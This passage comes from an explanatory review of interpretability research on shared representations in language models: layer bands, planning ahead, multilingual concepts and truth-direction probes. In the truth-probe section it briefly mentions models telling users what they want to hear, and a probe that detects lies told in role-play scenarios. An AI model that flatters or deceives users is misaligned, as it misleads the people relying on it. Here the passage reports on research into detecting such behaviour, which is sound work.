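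Some training methods go further and require the network to drop information. In one kind of self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, researchers make two altered copies of a photograph, perhaps by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the network to give both the same output. In the toy example, h would have to be the same for red and blue, which requires k to be 0.

Researchers who train networks this way usually add a few layers at the end, called a projection head, and discard them after training. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, report that discarding the head can raise accuracy on ImageNet by more than 30 percentage points. They call this "a little vexing", since the discarded output is the one that training directly improved. The toy example suggests that this happens because the output has to ignore every difference between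 the altered copies, including some that matter for other tasks.

### Where other tasks find the best features

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, looked for the same effect in language models, which are trained without an extra head that is later discarded. They used each layer's activations as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and tested these embeddings on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in missing words; and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

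In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The comparison slightly favours intermediate layers because there are many of them, and one may do well by luck. Luck might explain some of the smallest gains, but it is unlikely to explain a 16% gain or why the best layers were in similar places.

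By contrast, in most of the image models that Skean and colleagues tested (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy on ImageNet kept increasing up to the last layer. Only AIM, which predicts an image one patch at a time, was most accurate in its middle layers. The researchers conclude that the main cause of this middle peak is autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece from the pieces before it.

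Autoregressive training can't be the whole explanation, because BERT isn't autoregressive and its intermediate layers also did better than its last. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025), which learned by matching images with text, also has its best general-purpose features in intermediate layers. How much the new task differs from the training task seems to explain more. ViT learned from labelled images, so a test with image labels requires something close to its usual output. AIM has to produce the next patch, which is very different from naming the object. Researchers normally discard some of the final layers of MAE and DINOv2 after training, so the "last" layer in the comparison did not produce the training output.

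Comparisons with the human brain show a similar pattern. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes several studies that compare model activations with recordings of people's brains. The match is usually best in the middle layers or somewhat later, rather than in the final layer.

### Three bands in a language model

Good performance on new tasks doesn't show what a layer does in the model's own computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies this with the J-lens, which lists the words that a layer's activity makes the model more likely to say. The researchers divide Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers into an early band, a "workspace" from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, and a final "motor" band that drives the next token.

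One of their examples shows the last transition. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the top J-lens reading was "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word.

The researchers place the boundaries with several measurements. For each pair of layers, they used CKA to compare how the J-lens vectors are arranged relative to one another, which produced one block for roughly the first third of the layers, a long middle block and a short final one. Four other measures change at about the same depths:

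| Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top J-lens words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Sharply higher |
| How strongly the reading favours a few words (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falling |
| How often the same top word persists at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Back towards chance |
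| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Much larger | Slightly larger again |

Persistence at nearby positions is especially relevant to sharing because a reading that lasts for several tokens can't simply be a prediction of the next token, which changes at each position. In the final layers, the reading changes from token to token, as we would expect if those layers mainly determine the output.

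The late boundary is approximate. The researchers say they chose it somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition that separates a workspace representation from a motor one. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band too. The researchers also sampled only 25 layers, which makes the transitions look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual.

The early boundary is less certain, because every measure in the table depends on the J-lens. The average that the lens relies on may be a poor approximation for layers far from the end, so the early layers could contain content that the lens misses. Ostrow and colleagues give another reason to expect such gaps. The lens favours directions whose effect stays roughly constant across token positions, so it would have difficulty detecting information that the model uses briefly and then discards.

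Gurnee's group therefore tested the early boundary in a way that doesn't depend on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of the starting vectors for two countries:

mixture = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation fell on the line between its values for pure B (0) and pure A (1). In the early layers, this position moved smoothly as α increased. From about 38% depth onwards, it stayed near one end until α reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. The model therefore settles on one country at about the depth where the lens becomes informative, so the boundary reflects something in the network. Several tasks could still use the earlier representations, because a layer that holds a mixture of two countries can pass on useful information about both.

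Depth also can't show whether a particular representation is shared across tasks or tied to one kind of output. The bands describe what is typical of a layer, and a representation that serves only one kind of output could be at any depth. The representation of line length that guides Sonnet 4.5's line breaks, for example, may serve only that purpose.

### Detecting a word and promoting a word

Another way to measure the change is to check whether each feature responds to particular words or makes the model produce them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) did this for sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, sampling 100 features from every layer. They used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens most associated with each feature, then calculated two scores.

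The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on its list of 20 associated tokens. A feature that responds to "primary" and has "primary" on its list scores highly.

For the output score, the researchers strongly amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience,". They took whichever of the 20 tokens the model then ranked highest and calculated

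P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P when the feature is amplified minus P when it is not. If amplification gives "hair" a probability of 0.8 and ranks it near the top, the score is about 0.8.

Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Those in between scored low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles.

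Two examples show the difference. A feature in layer 8 responded to "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model mostly repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

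The "primary" feature affected the output only through what later layers did with it. We would expect this of a representation of the input that later computation uses. However, these layers might use it for only one purpose, and Arad and colleagues didn't test it on a second task.

A high output score isn't enough to call a feature output-tied either. A feature can promote a word and also feed other computations, as the J-lens direction for "France" does. This may be part of the reason why output features become common after two-thirds of the network's depth in Gemma, while the motor band in Claude starts at about 92%. (The models and methods also differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

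Low scores in the middle layers are ambiguous too. A feature for formal writing might slightly affect thousands of words. It would score low on both measures whether one task used it or many, because both measures rely on a list of 20 tokens.

The difference between detecting something and acting on it extends beyond single words. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that language models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

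### Does a model prepare for later tokens?

When a language model predicts a token, it also produces activations that later positions can use through attention. Each position is therefore part of several predictions. A later position can use what an earlier one computed only if there are layers left to attend to it, so it cannot use the vector after the last layer. Any information useful for later tokens must be in the residual stream before that point.

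*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two explanations for why earlier activations contain information about later tokens, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. With pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that it doesn't need there, because it will help later. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the current token, and this happens to help with later ones too. Breadcrumbs are a form of sharing, since the same representation is used for both the current prediction and a later one.

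Ordinary training allows pre-caching because it adds up the losses at all positions. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the total gradient is

Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θᵢ) + Σ ∇ℓⱼ(θᵢ) for every i < j

The first part adjusts the computation at each position to improve the prediction there, and the second adjusts it to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed the second part and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still learn to read earlier activations, but training doesn't adjust those activations to help later predictions. If the model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must be important for the task.

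They first tested this on an artificial task where preparation helps. At each position the model receives a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but with probability p it must add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers. The easy solution is for every position to compute sin(10x) for its own number in the first layer, even though it doesn't need that value for its own answer, so that later positions only have to add ten values.

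With p at 0.3, an ordinary two-layer transformer had a loss of 0.003, while a myopic one had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with p at 0.01, when the model never needs about 90% of the sines, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10. Probes showed that after the first layer, the ordinary model had computed the sine at each position. Its last hidden state still contained several earlier numbers that the output did not depend on, which is the k = 1 case in the example about shapes and colours.

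Ordinary text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and measured how well they predicted the next token, where a lower loss is better:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model still got 1.93 of that, or about 94%, so a small model can do nearly as well without preparing anything for later tokens. In another test, a model received the ordinary model's past activations and was trained to minimize only the loss at the current token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model only slightly worse at the current one.

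Pre-caching became more important as Pythia models got larger, up to 2.8 billion weights. But Wu and colleagues started these runs from models that had already had ordinary training, because they didn't have enough data to train large models from scratch. Some of the difference may therefore come from undoing what the models had already learned.

Later work supports both explanations. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps on activity in Gemma 2 to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. The maps relied less on pre-cached features than on features that directly help predict the current token, which the paper calls strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, a linear map shows only what can be decoded, and the model might use the pre-cached features in some other way.

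*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) starts from the opposite concern, that storing information for later interferes with predicting the current token. It tests a design that assigns the two jobs to different token positions. At every scale tested, it did better than two other designs that added tokens and computation without separating the jobs. This suggests that doing both jobs at one position worsens performance, even though Wu and colleagues found very little such effect in GPT-2.

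How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's internal activity contains about its later outputs. When the model generated text from an artificial grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens, but in a long path-finding task the activity still contained a good deal of information about tokens further ahead.

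Some models also choose a future word early enough for it to affect the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. When a sentence was going to end in "accountant", the models that could plan had features for that word, and these features made them write "an" instead of "a". The same representation affects both the article and the later noun, so it can't be tied to the next token alone. The ability to plan increased with model size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

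Rhymes also show why decoding a future word isn't enough to establish a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families the first line of a couplet. A linear probe at the end of that line could predict the coming rhyme in all three families, generally more accurately in larger models. But replacing the activity there with activity from another prompt had almost no effect in any model except Gemma 3 27B. The other models kept getting the information from the word they had to rhyme with, not from the copy at the end of the line.

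In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme word determines the result in the earlier layers, but from around layer 30 the end of the line determines it instead. Ma and Rui traced about 90% of this transfer to five attention heads.

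## Do different languages and modalities draw on one representation of a concept?

Different languages often draw on one representation of a concept, at least for simple concepts and in a model's middle layers. Images and sounds seem to reach the same representation too, but images may reach it too late for the model to use it fully. A model can represent the right concept and still answer wrongly because it fails to convert the concept into the required language.

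Asking a model the same question in different languages is a cleaner test of sharing than comparing most pairs of tasks. Addition and judging film reviews need different information, so they may have separate representations because there is little to share. But a question about the opposite of "small" has the same content in English, French and Chinese. English and Chinese have hardly any tokens in common, so shared spelling can't explain a shared representation. The required outputs also differ, so activity that only makes a model write "big" doesn't help it write 大, the Chinese word for "big".

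A model asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages could use one shared concept, as the hub network does. It would turn the question into a state that doesn't depend on the language, find the opposite, and then put the result into words. Or, like the two-path network, it could store the fact that "large" is the opposite of "small" separately for each language.

### The opposite of "small"

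In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features influenced the answer. Features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite were active in all three languages, and together they activated features for largeness. Other features, such as those that respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, tracked the language of the prompt and determined which language the model answered in.

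The researchers placed 27 features in the multilingual part of this mechanism, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams, so the model relied on a somewhat different set of these features in each language.

They then changed the operation, the word and the language separately. To change the operation, they suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. If Chinese had its own mechanism for opposites and synonyms, the features from English should have had no effect on the Chinese prompt or produced an English word. They changed the word in the same way, using features for heat from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. This is evidence against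 a separate set of word meanings for each language. Finally, they replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language. The answer changed language but kept its meaning, so the model doesn't need to work out the opposite again for each output language.

For the synonym swap, the researchers had to set the features to six times their normal strength, and the answer began to change at about four times normal strength in every language. A path that normally contributes very little might dominate at six times its normal strength. The swap is therefore better evidence that the Chinese answer can depend on these features than that it usually depends on them heavily.

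To see how general the pattern is, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded every feature that became active anywhere in each one. For each pair of languages and each layer they calculated

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, and the middle layers much less so. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. This measure only counts which features are active, but together with the swaps it suggests that larger models share more across languages.

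However, the researchers describe English as the default output of Claude 3.5 Haiku's multilingual representation. The multilingual features for largeness often have a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific features.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a similar experiment on a newer model. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the model answers 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens lists the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for these two English words with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). Since changing the English directions changed the Chinese answer, the English readings are more than a by-product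 of the lens.

But the swap may have a simpler explanation. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that word vectors in different languages are often aligned, so the step from "good" to "bad" may be nearly the same as the step from "bueno" to "malo". If the step from "big" to "long" also matches the step from 大 to 长, the swap could have pushed the model directly towards the new Chinese word without changing a shared concept. This objection applies less to swapping something the model must still compute with, such as "small" for "hot".

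### Moving the concept and the language separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a model can change a concept and its language independently. They gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, each with five solved examples. One asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

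| Layer where they copied the vector | Answer to the lemon prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, the copied vector already contained the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The model therefore determines the output language a few layers before the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that a group led by Constanza Fierro found the opposite order when models recall facts.

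The result leaves open whether the model has one concept of a book shared across languages or a German concept that it translates into Italian. For ten languages, a model with shared concepts needs 10 output mechanisms, one per language, while a model whose concepts are each tied to a language needs 90 translation mechanisms, one for each direction between each pair of languages.

To separate these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues recorded the vector for "book" in five prompts whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They averaged the five vectors and put the result in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each vector is the sum of a concept part z and a language part, then

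average = z(book) + average of the five language parts

Averaging vectors across languages preserves the concept only if its representation, z, is the same in every language. If the vectors were tied to particular languages, the researchers expected averaging to produce a confused mixture. With the averaged vector, the model was more likely to write "book" in Chinese than with a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages didn't produce this improvement. Averaging across languages also helped in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

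This rules out codes that interfere with each other, but not necessarily codes that can coexist. The average could contain separate German and Dutch codes for "book", each with its own path to the Chinese word, like the averaged country direction in the two-path network. That arrangement would need many more mechanisms, so a shared concept is the simpler explanation.

A further experiment gives evidence that representations are shared across tasks as well as languages. Dumas and colleagues inserted the averaged vectors into a prompt that asks for a definition instead of a translation. The model's definitions were about as good as, or better than, those it wrote when asked about the word directly. Vectors from translation prompts worked about as well as vectors from definition prompts. However, they tested only simple concepts, mostly things one could draw, and no words that lack a close equivalent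 in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### The semantic hub

Wu's group extended the idea beyond languages. They hypothesize that a model's middle layers map text, code, images and sounds into one space, where inputs with similar meanings are close together. They call this space a semantic hub, after a theory that the human brain has a central store of meaning connected to separate areas for sight, hearing and so on.

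The first experiments compared internal states for inputs that mean the same thing. The states for English sentences were closer to those for their Chinese translations than to those for unrelated Chinese sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. Likewise, the state for "5+3" was closer to the state for "two plus six" than to the states for expressions with other values, although the two share no symbols or number words. Pictures were closer to their own captions than to other captions, and sounds were closer to their own labels.

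The hub also tends to resemble whichever language dominated training. When Llama 3 processes Chinese text, the logit lens gives English words a higher probability than Chinese ones from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan 2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the logit lens shows Chinese words in the middle layers when the text is English. BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mix, and no language clearly dominates. Its states for a sentence and its translation are still similar, so a hub doesn't have to be in any one language.

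Similar states could still be a side effect that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues therefore used English words to change how models process other kinds of input:

| Input | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | Added the difference between "good" and "bad" | Shifted the sentiment about as well as words in the text's own language |
| Sums such as "4=1+" | Pushed the next number one lower with English number words | Up to over 90% became "2+1" instead of "3" |
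| Python code | Added the difference between "start" and "end" inside a call to the range function | Up to 67% of calls gained a starting value |
| An image with two colours | Replaced one colour with the English word for a third | Over 80% of answers correct at the best layer |
| Animal sounds | Added the difference between two animals' names | Shifted the answer to whether the animal is a mammal |

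The interventions on images and sounds rule out the most alternative explanations, including that an inserted word simply makes the model say that word, whatever the question. When the image had two colours, Wu and colleagues counted a success only if the model named both the new colour and the one they had left alone, so a general tendency to say "green" would not have been enough. In the sound experiment, the model had to answer "yes" or "no", so it had to use the inserted animal to work out the answer.

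The arithmetic result is less convincing than it looks. Wu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign that the change inside the model affected its reasoning. The change explains the 2 in "4=1+2", but the model may have added the "+1" only because the text it had already written was 1 short of 4.

### The same task in text and images

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found much less sharing when they compared the components that process text and images. They gave three vision-language models (Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) five tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In one task, the model had to count the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. Each prompt had a data part (the list or the picture), a query part (the question) and a final token where the model produced its answer.

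For each version, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit of attention heads and single neurons that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They measured overlap as the share of components in either circuit that belong to both, and adjusted it for chance:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − overlap of random circuits) / (1 − overlap of random circuits)

The average was 18%, with almost zero for the data, 12% for the query and 38% for the final token. The low figure for the query is striking because the question uses essentially the same words in both versions.

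The researchers then exchanged parts of the circuits, for example by replacing the text circuit's query components with those from the image circuit. Exchanging the query components or the components at the final token had little effect on performance, but exchanging the data components reduced it to the level obtained with random components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models process text and image data with separate functions, then perform similar functions with different components.

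Neither test shows whether the two versions use the same representation of "banana". The exchange changes which components stay intact but copies no activity from one version to the other. Two different sets of neurons could also read the same direction in the residual stream. The overlap includes single neurons, which differ considerably even between examples of one text task, so the 18% figure may partly reflect the size of the units compared.

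The model's activations provide better evidence. Nikankin and colleagues compared the vector for each piece of an image with the vectors for the equivalent text. The similarity rose gradually through the layers and was high only in the late ones. By then, the model had already moved the relevant image information to later token positions. If a shared representation forms only in the late layers, it forms too late for the model to make full use of it in answering the question.

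They tested this with back-patching, which moves late representations to earlier layers. They ran the model once, recorded the image's vectors in a late layer, and ran it again with those vectors inserted in an earlier layer. This made the more text-like vectors available when the model processed later tokens. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text.

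Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which might help by itself. When the researchers back-patched text instead, the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The benefit varied by task. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on judging the mood of a scene, but no model gained more than 2.4 points on recalling facts about a pictured person or place. The researchers also searched for the best pair of layers, so the reported gains may be somewhat inflated.

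These results are compatible with a semantic hub. Wu's group measured whether images are represented more like their own captions than like other captions. Images can pass that test and still be too different from text, or align with it too late, for the model to use them as well as text. However, about two thirds of the performance gap between images and text remains after back-patching, and late alignment may not be the reason for the remaining gap.

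### Facts that a model knows in only one language

A model may answer a factual question correctly in English and get it wrong in another language. This is easy to explain if the model stores facts separately for each language, because it might have learned the fact only in English. If the languages share one representation, the model must be failing either to retrieve the fact when asked in the other language or to convert the answer into that language.

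Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, found that Llama 2 and BLOOM sometimes fail to convert an answer into the language of the question. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 has "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answers 多伦多 (Toronto). A separate store of Chinese facts that lacked this one couldn't have produced "Ottawa".

They also checked what the model's states have in common across languages by comparing a question about Canada's capital with different questions in another language. In Llama 2, the states for questions about different relations, such as a capital and an official language, began to diverge at around layer 9, and those for questions about the capitals of different countries diverged from layer 12. The states for the same question in two languages stayed similar until about layer 28, so between layers 12 and 28 they seem to represent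 the particular fact and not just the kind of question. This evidence comes from similarity alone, but bypassing the final layers also improved accuracy and consistency between languages, as we would expect if those layers were causing errors.

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a minority of Llama 3.2 3B's errors came from failing to convert a correct English answer into the target language. The test covered 2,862 facts in six languages, and the model answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the logit lens showed the correct English answer in the middle layers. In the other 78.3%, the correct answer was never the top prediction in English or the target language.

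The model could evidently do many of the conversions it failed to make, so the failures don't come from a simple inability to translate. When the researchers gave it the English answers and asked for translations, it got 56.1% right. They took the average difference in activity between translation prompts and factual questions, and added it at layer 21 while the model answered factual questions. Among questions where the internal English answer was correct, this raised the share of correct final answers from 39.56% to 67.74%.

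The remaining 78.3% of errors are harder to interpret. The model may not have learned some of these facts in any language, but Lu and colleagues also found signs that it fails to retrieve facts it has learned. In English, a word for the requested relation, such as "religion", was the top reading at the last token in 43.3% of prompts at layer 16, compared with 32.65% in other languages. Giving the model a few solved examples brought the other languages closer to English. The researchers then made a second vector from such examples, meant to steer the model towards recalling a fact. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by up to 37.6 points in the weakest language.

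These vectors are the best evidence that the model can have a fact but fail to access it. Each vector is the same for every language and every fact, so it can't contain the information that Thailand's main religion is Buddhism. If adding it produces the right answer, the model must have had the fact already. This argument applies only to the errors that the vectors corrected, and many errors remained.

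*PolyFact* (2026), which compares ways to make models more consistent across languages, cites evidence that further training on translated texts can improve translation without improving recall of facts across languages. That would make sense if models often fail before they have an answer to translate.

A possible cause is interference between a fact and the language of the question. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) measured how much the representation of each English fact overlaps with the directions that another language typically uses. Models were generally more likely to fail in that language on facts with more overlap. Overlap predicted failure better than chance in nine languages, but Japanese was at chance in Llama 2 7B and Chinese was slightly below chance in Qwen 2.5 14B. The result fits a shared representation that other activity can disturb, although it is only a correlation.

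The model may also fail to recognise what the question is about. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models seldom answer consistently when they don't map the names of people and places to similar internal states across languages. Adding the English name to a question in another language substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. This shows that the model had stored the fact but didn't retrieve it from the original name. It doesn't show that all languages share the stored fact equally, because the model may have stored it under the English name alone. It could then answer a question in another language only by first linking the name in the question to its representation of the English name.

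## Is there one representation of truth for every kind of task?

Nobody has found a direction that represents truth for every kind of task. In the middle layers of fairly capable models, one direction can separate true from false statements on many topics, but it often fails when the model has to count or tells users what they want to hear. Researchers disagree about what these failures mean, partly because most of the evidence comes from probes.

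Truth is a demanding test of whether representations are shared across tasks. Nearly every task has right and wrong answers, so a general representation of truth would be useful for almost all of them, while a concept like "large" matters only to some questions.

### Fitting a truth direction

A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. To find one, a researcher gives the model many labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan", and records the residual stream at the end of each. The simplest method then subtracts one average from the other:

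θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. To classify a new statement, the researcher subtracts the overall average from its activation, takes the dot product with θ, and labels the statement true if the result is positive.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method in *The Geometry of Truth* to argue that the larger Llama 2 models have a general representation of truth. In the models with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes fitted only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

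Marks and Tegmark also checked that the representation of truth didn't just reflect how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. Probes fitted on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where probable sentences tend to be false. However, they studied only factual statements. They explicitly left out whether an answer to a question is correct and whether a model is being deceptive, so their early claim covers many topics but few kinds of task.

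### Why "not" can reverse the result

Levinstein and Herrmann tested an earlier truth classifier on the kind of statement it was trained on, but with "not" inserted, and its accuracy fell by roughly 20%. They concluded that it had learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

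a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning depends on negation. The product τp is +1 whenever the sentence would be true without its "not". So t_P tracks whether Paris is in France, and t_G tracks whether the whole sentence is true.

Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and ignore μ. A direction fitted on the two affirmative sentences below points along (1, 2).

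| Sentence | True? | Activation | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe gets both negated sentences wrong, although the first number alone would classify all four correctly. In general, a true negated statement gets the score

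(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The probe therefore swaps true and false on negated statements if t_P is longer than t_G, can't tell true ones from false ones if the lengths are equal, and works if t_G is longer.

Bürger and colleagues measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. At layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, t_G reached 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or". A classifier based on t_G and trained only on simple statements distinguished lies from honest replies with 94% accuracy in role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent hides a termite problem from a buyer.

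Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the effect of negation depends on the layer. They fitted probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The probes at layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. The probes at the middle layers worked on both.

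The balance between the two directions changes at about the same depths. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explain about 33% each, and after that t_G explains more. We would expect this order if the model first computes whether Paris is in France and then applies the "not". Bürger's group happened to study the layer where the two are equal, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage of processing rather than a fixed property of the model. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in Llama 2 13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned.

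Whether a truth probe generalizes also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

### Right and wrong answers to questions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reach a much more negative conclusion. They let a model answer questions and trained linear probes to predict from its activity whether each answer was correct. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and seven sets of questions:

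- general knowledge: Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA
- questions about a given passage: SQuAD
- biology: BioASQ
- arithmetic and maths word problems: SVAMP and GSM8K

They trained one probe on each of the seven datasets and tested it on all seven, measuring performance by AUROC. Probes trained on any of the three general knowledge sets also worked on the other two. Probes transferred less well to or from the biology and maths sets, and accuracy fell considerably in most transfers between different kinds of question.

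The directions of the probes' weights followed the same pattern. In Qwen, the cosine similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of probes, but above 0.7 for the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes. Probes with more similar weights also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. When Azizian and colleagues forced each probe to use only a few of the 3,584 numbers in Qwen's vectors, most pairs shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

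"Orthogonal" seems too strong a word for these similarities. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even a similarity of 0.2 would be far above chance.

Training on more tasks helped only if they included the one being tested. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset alone. But a probe trained on all seven did almost as well on each as the single-dataset probes, and so did the sum of those seven probes. This doesn't show that the tasks share a representation. If correct answers lie along (1, 0) for one task and along (0, 1) for another, a probe along (1, 1) will work on both.

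Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes trained on simple statements also worked for question answering. They used layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on MMLU exam questions and on TriviaQA. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU. On TriviaQA, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. The best probe accepted 80% of the answers. Of those, 64% were correct, so about 20% of the rejected answers were correct.

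Some of the disagreement comes from different standards for successful transfer. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, while Azizian and colleagues compare each probe with one trained on the target task. If a transferred probe scored 0.7 and a probe trained on the target task scored 0.85, the first group would report a success and the second a failure.

The training data also differed. Bao's probes for question answering were trained on affirmative and negated statements on six topics, which makes it harder to rely on a cue that works for only one of them. Azizian's probes were mostly trained on a single dataset.

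Depth may also contribute, because Azizian's main results come from the last layer, and a general representation of truth could exist in earlier layers and be gone by then. But the results were similar at 75% of the model's depth, so the choice of the last layer can't be the full explanation.

### Counting and arithmetic

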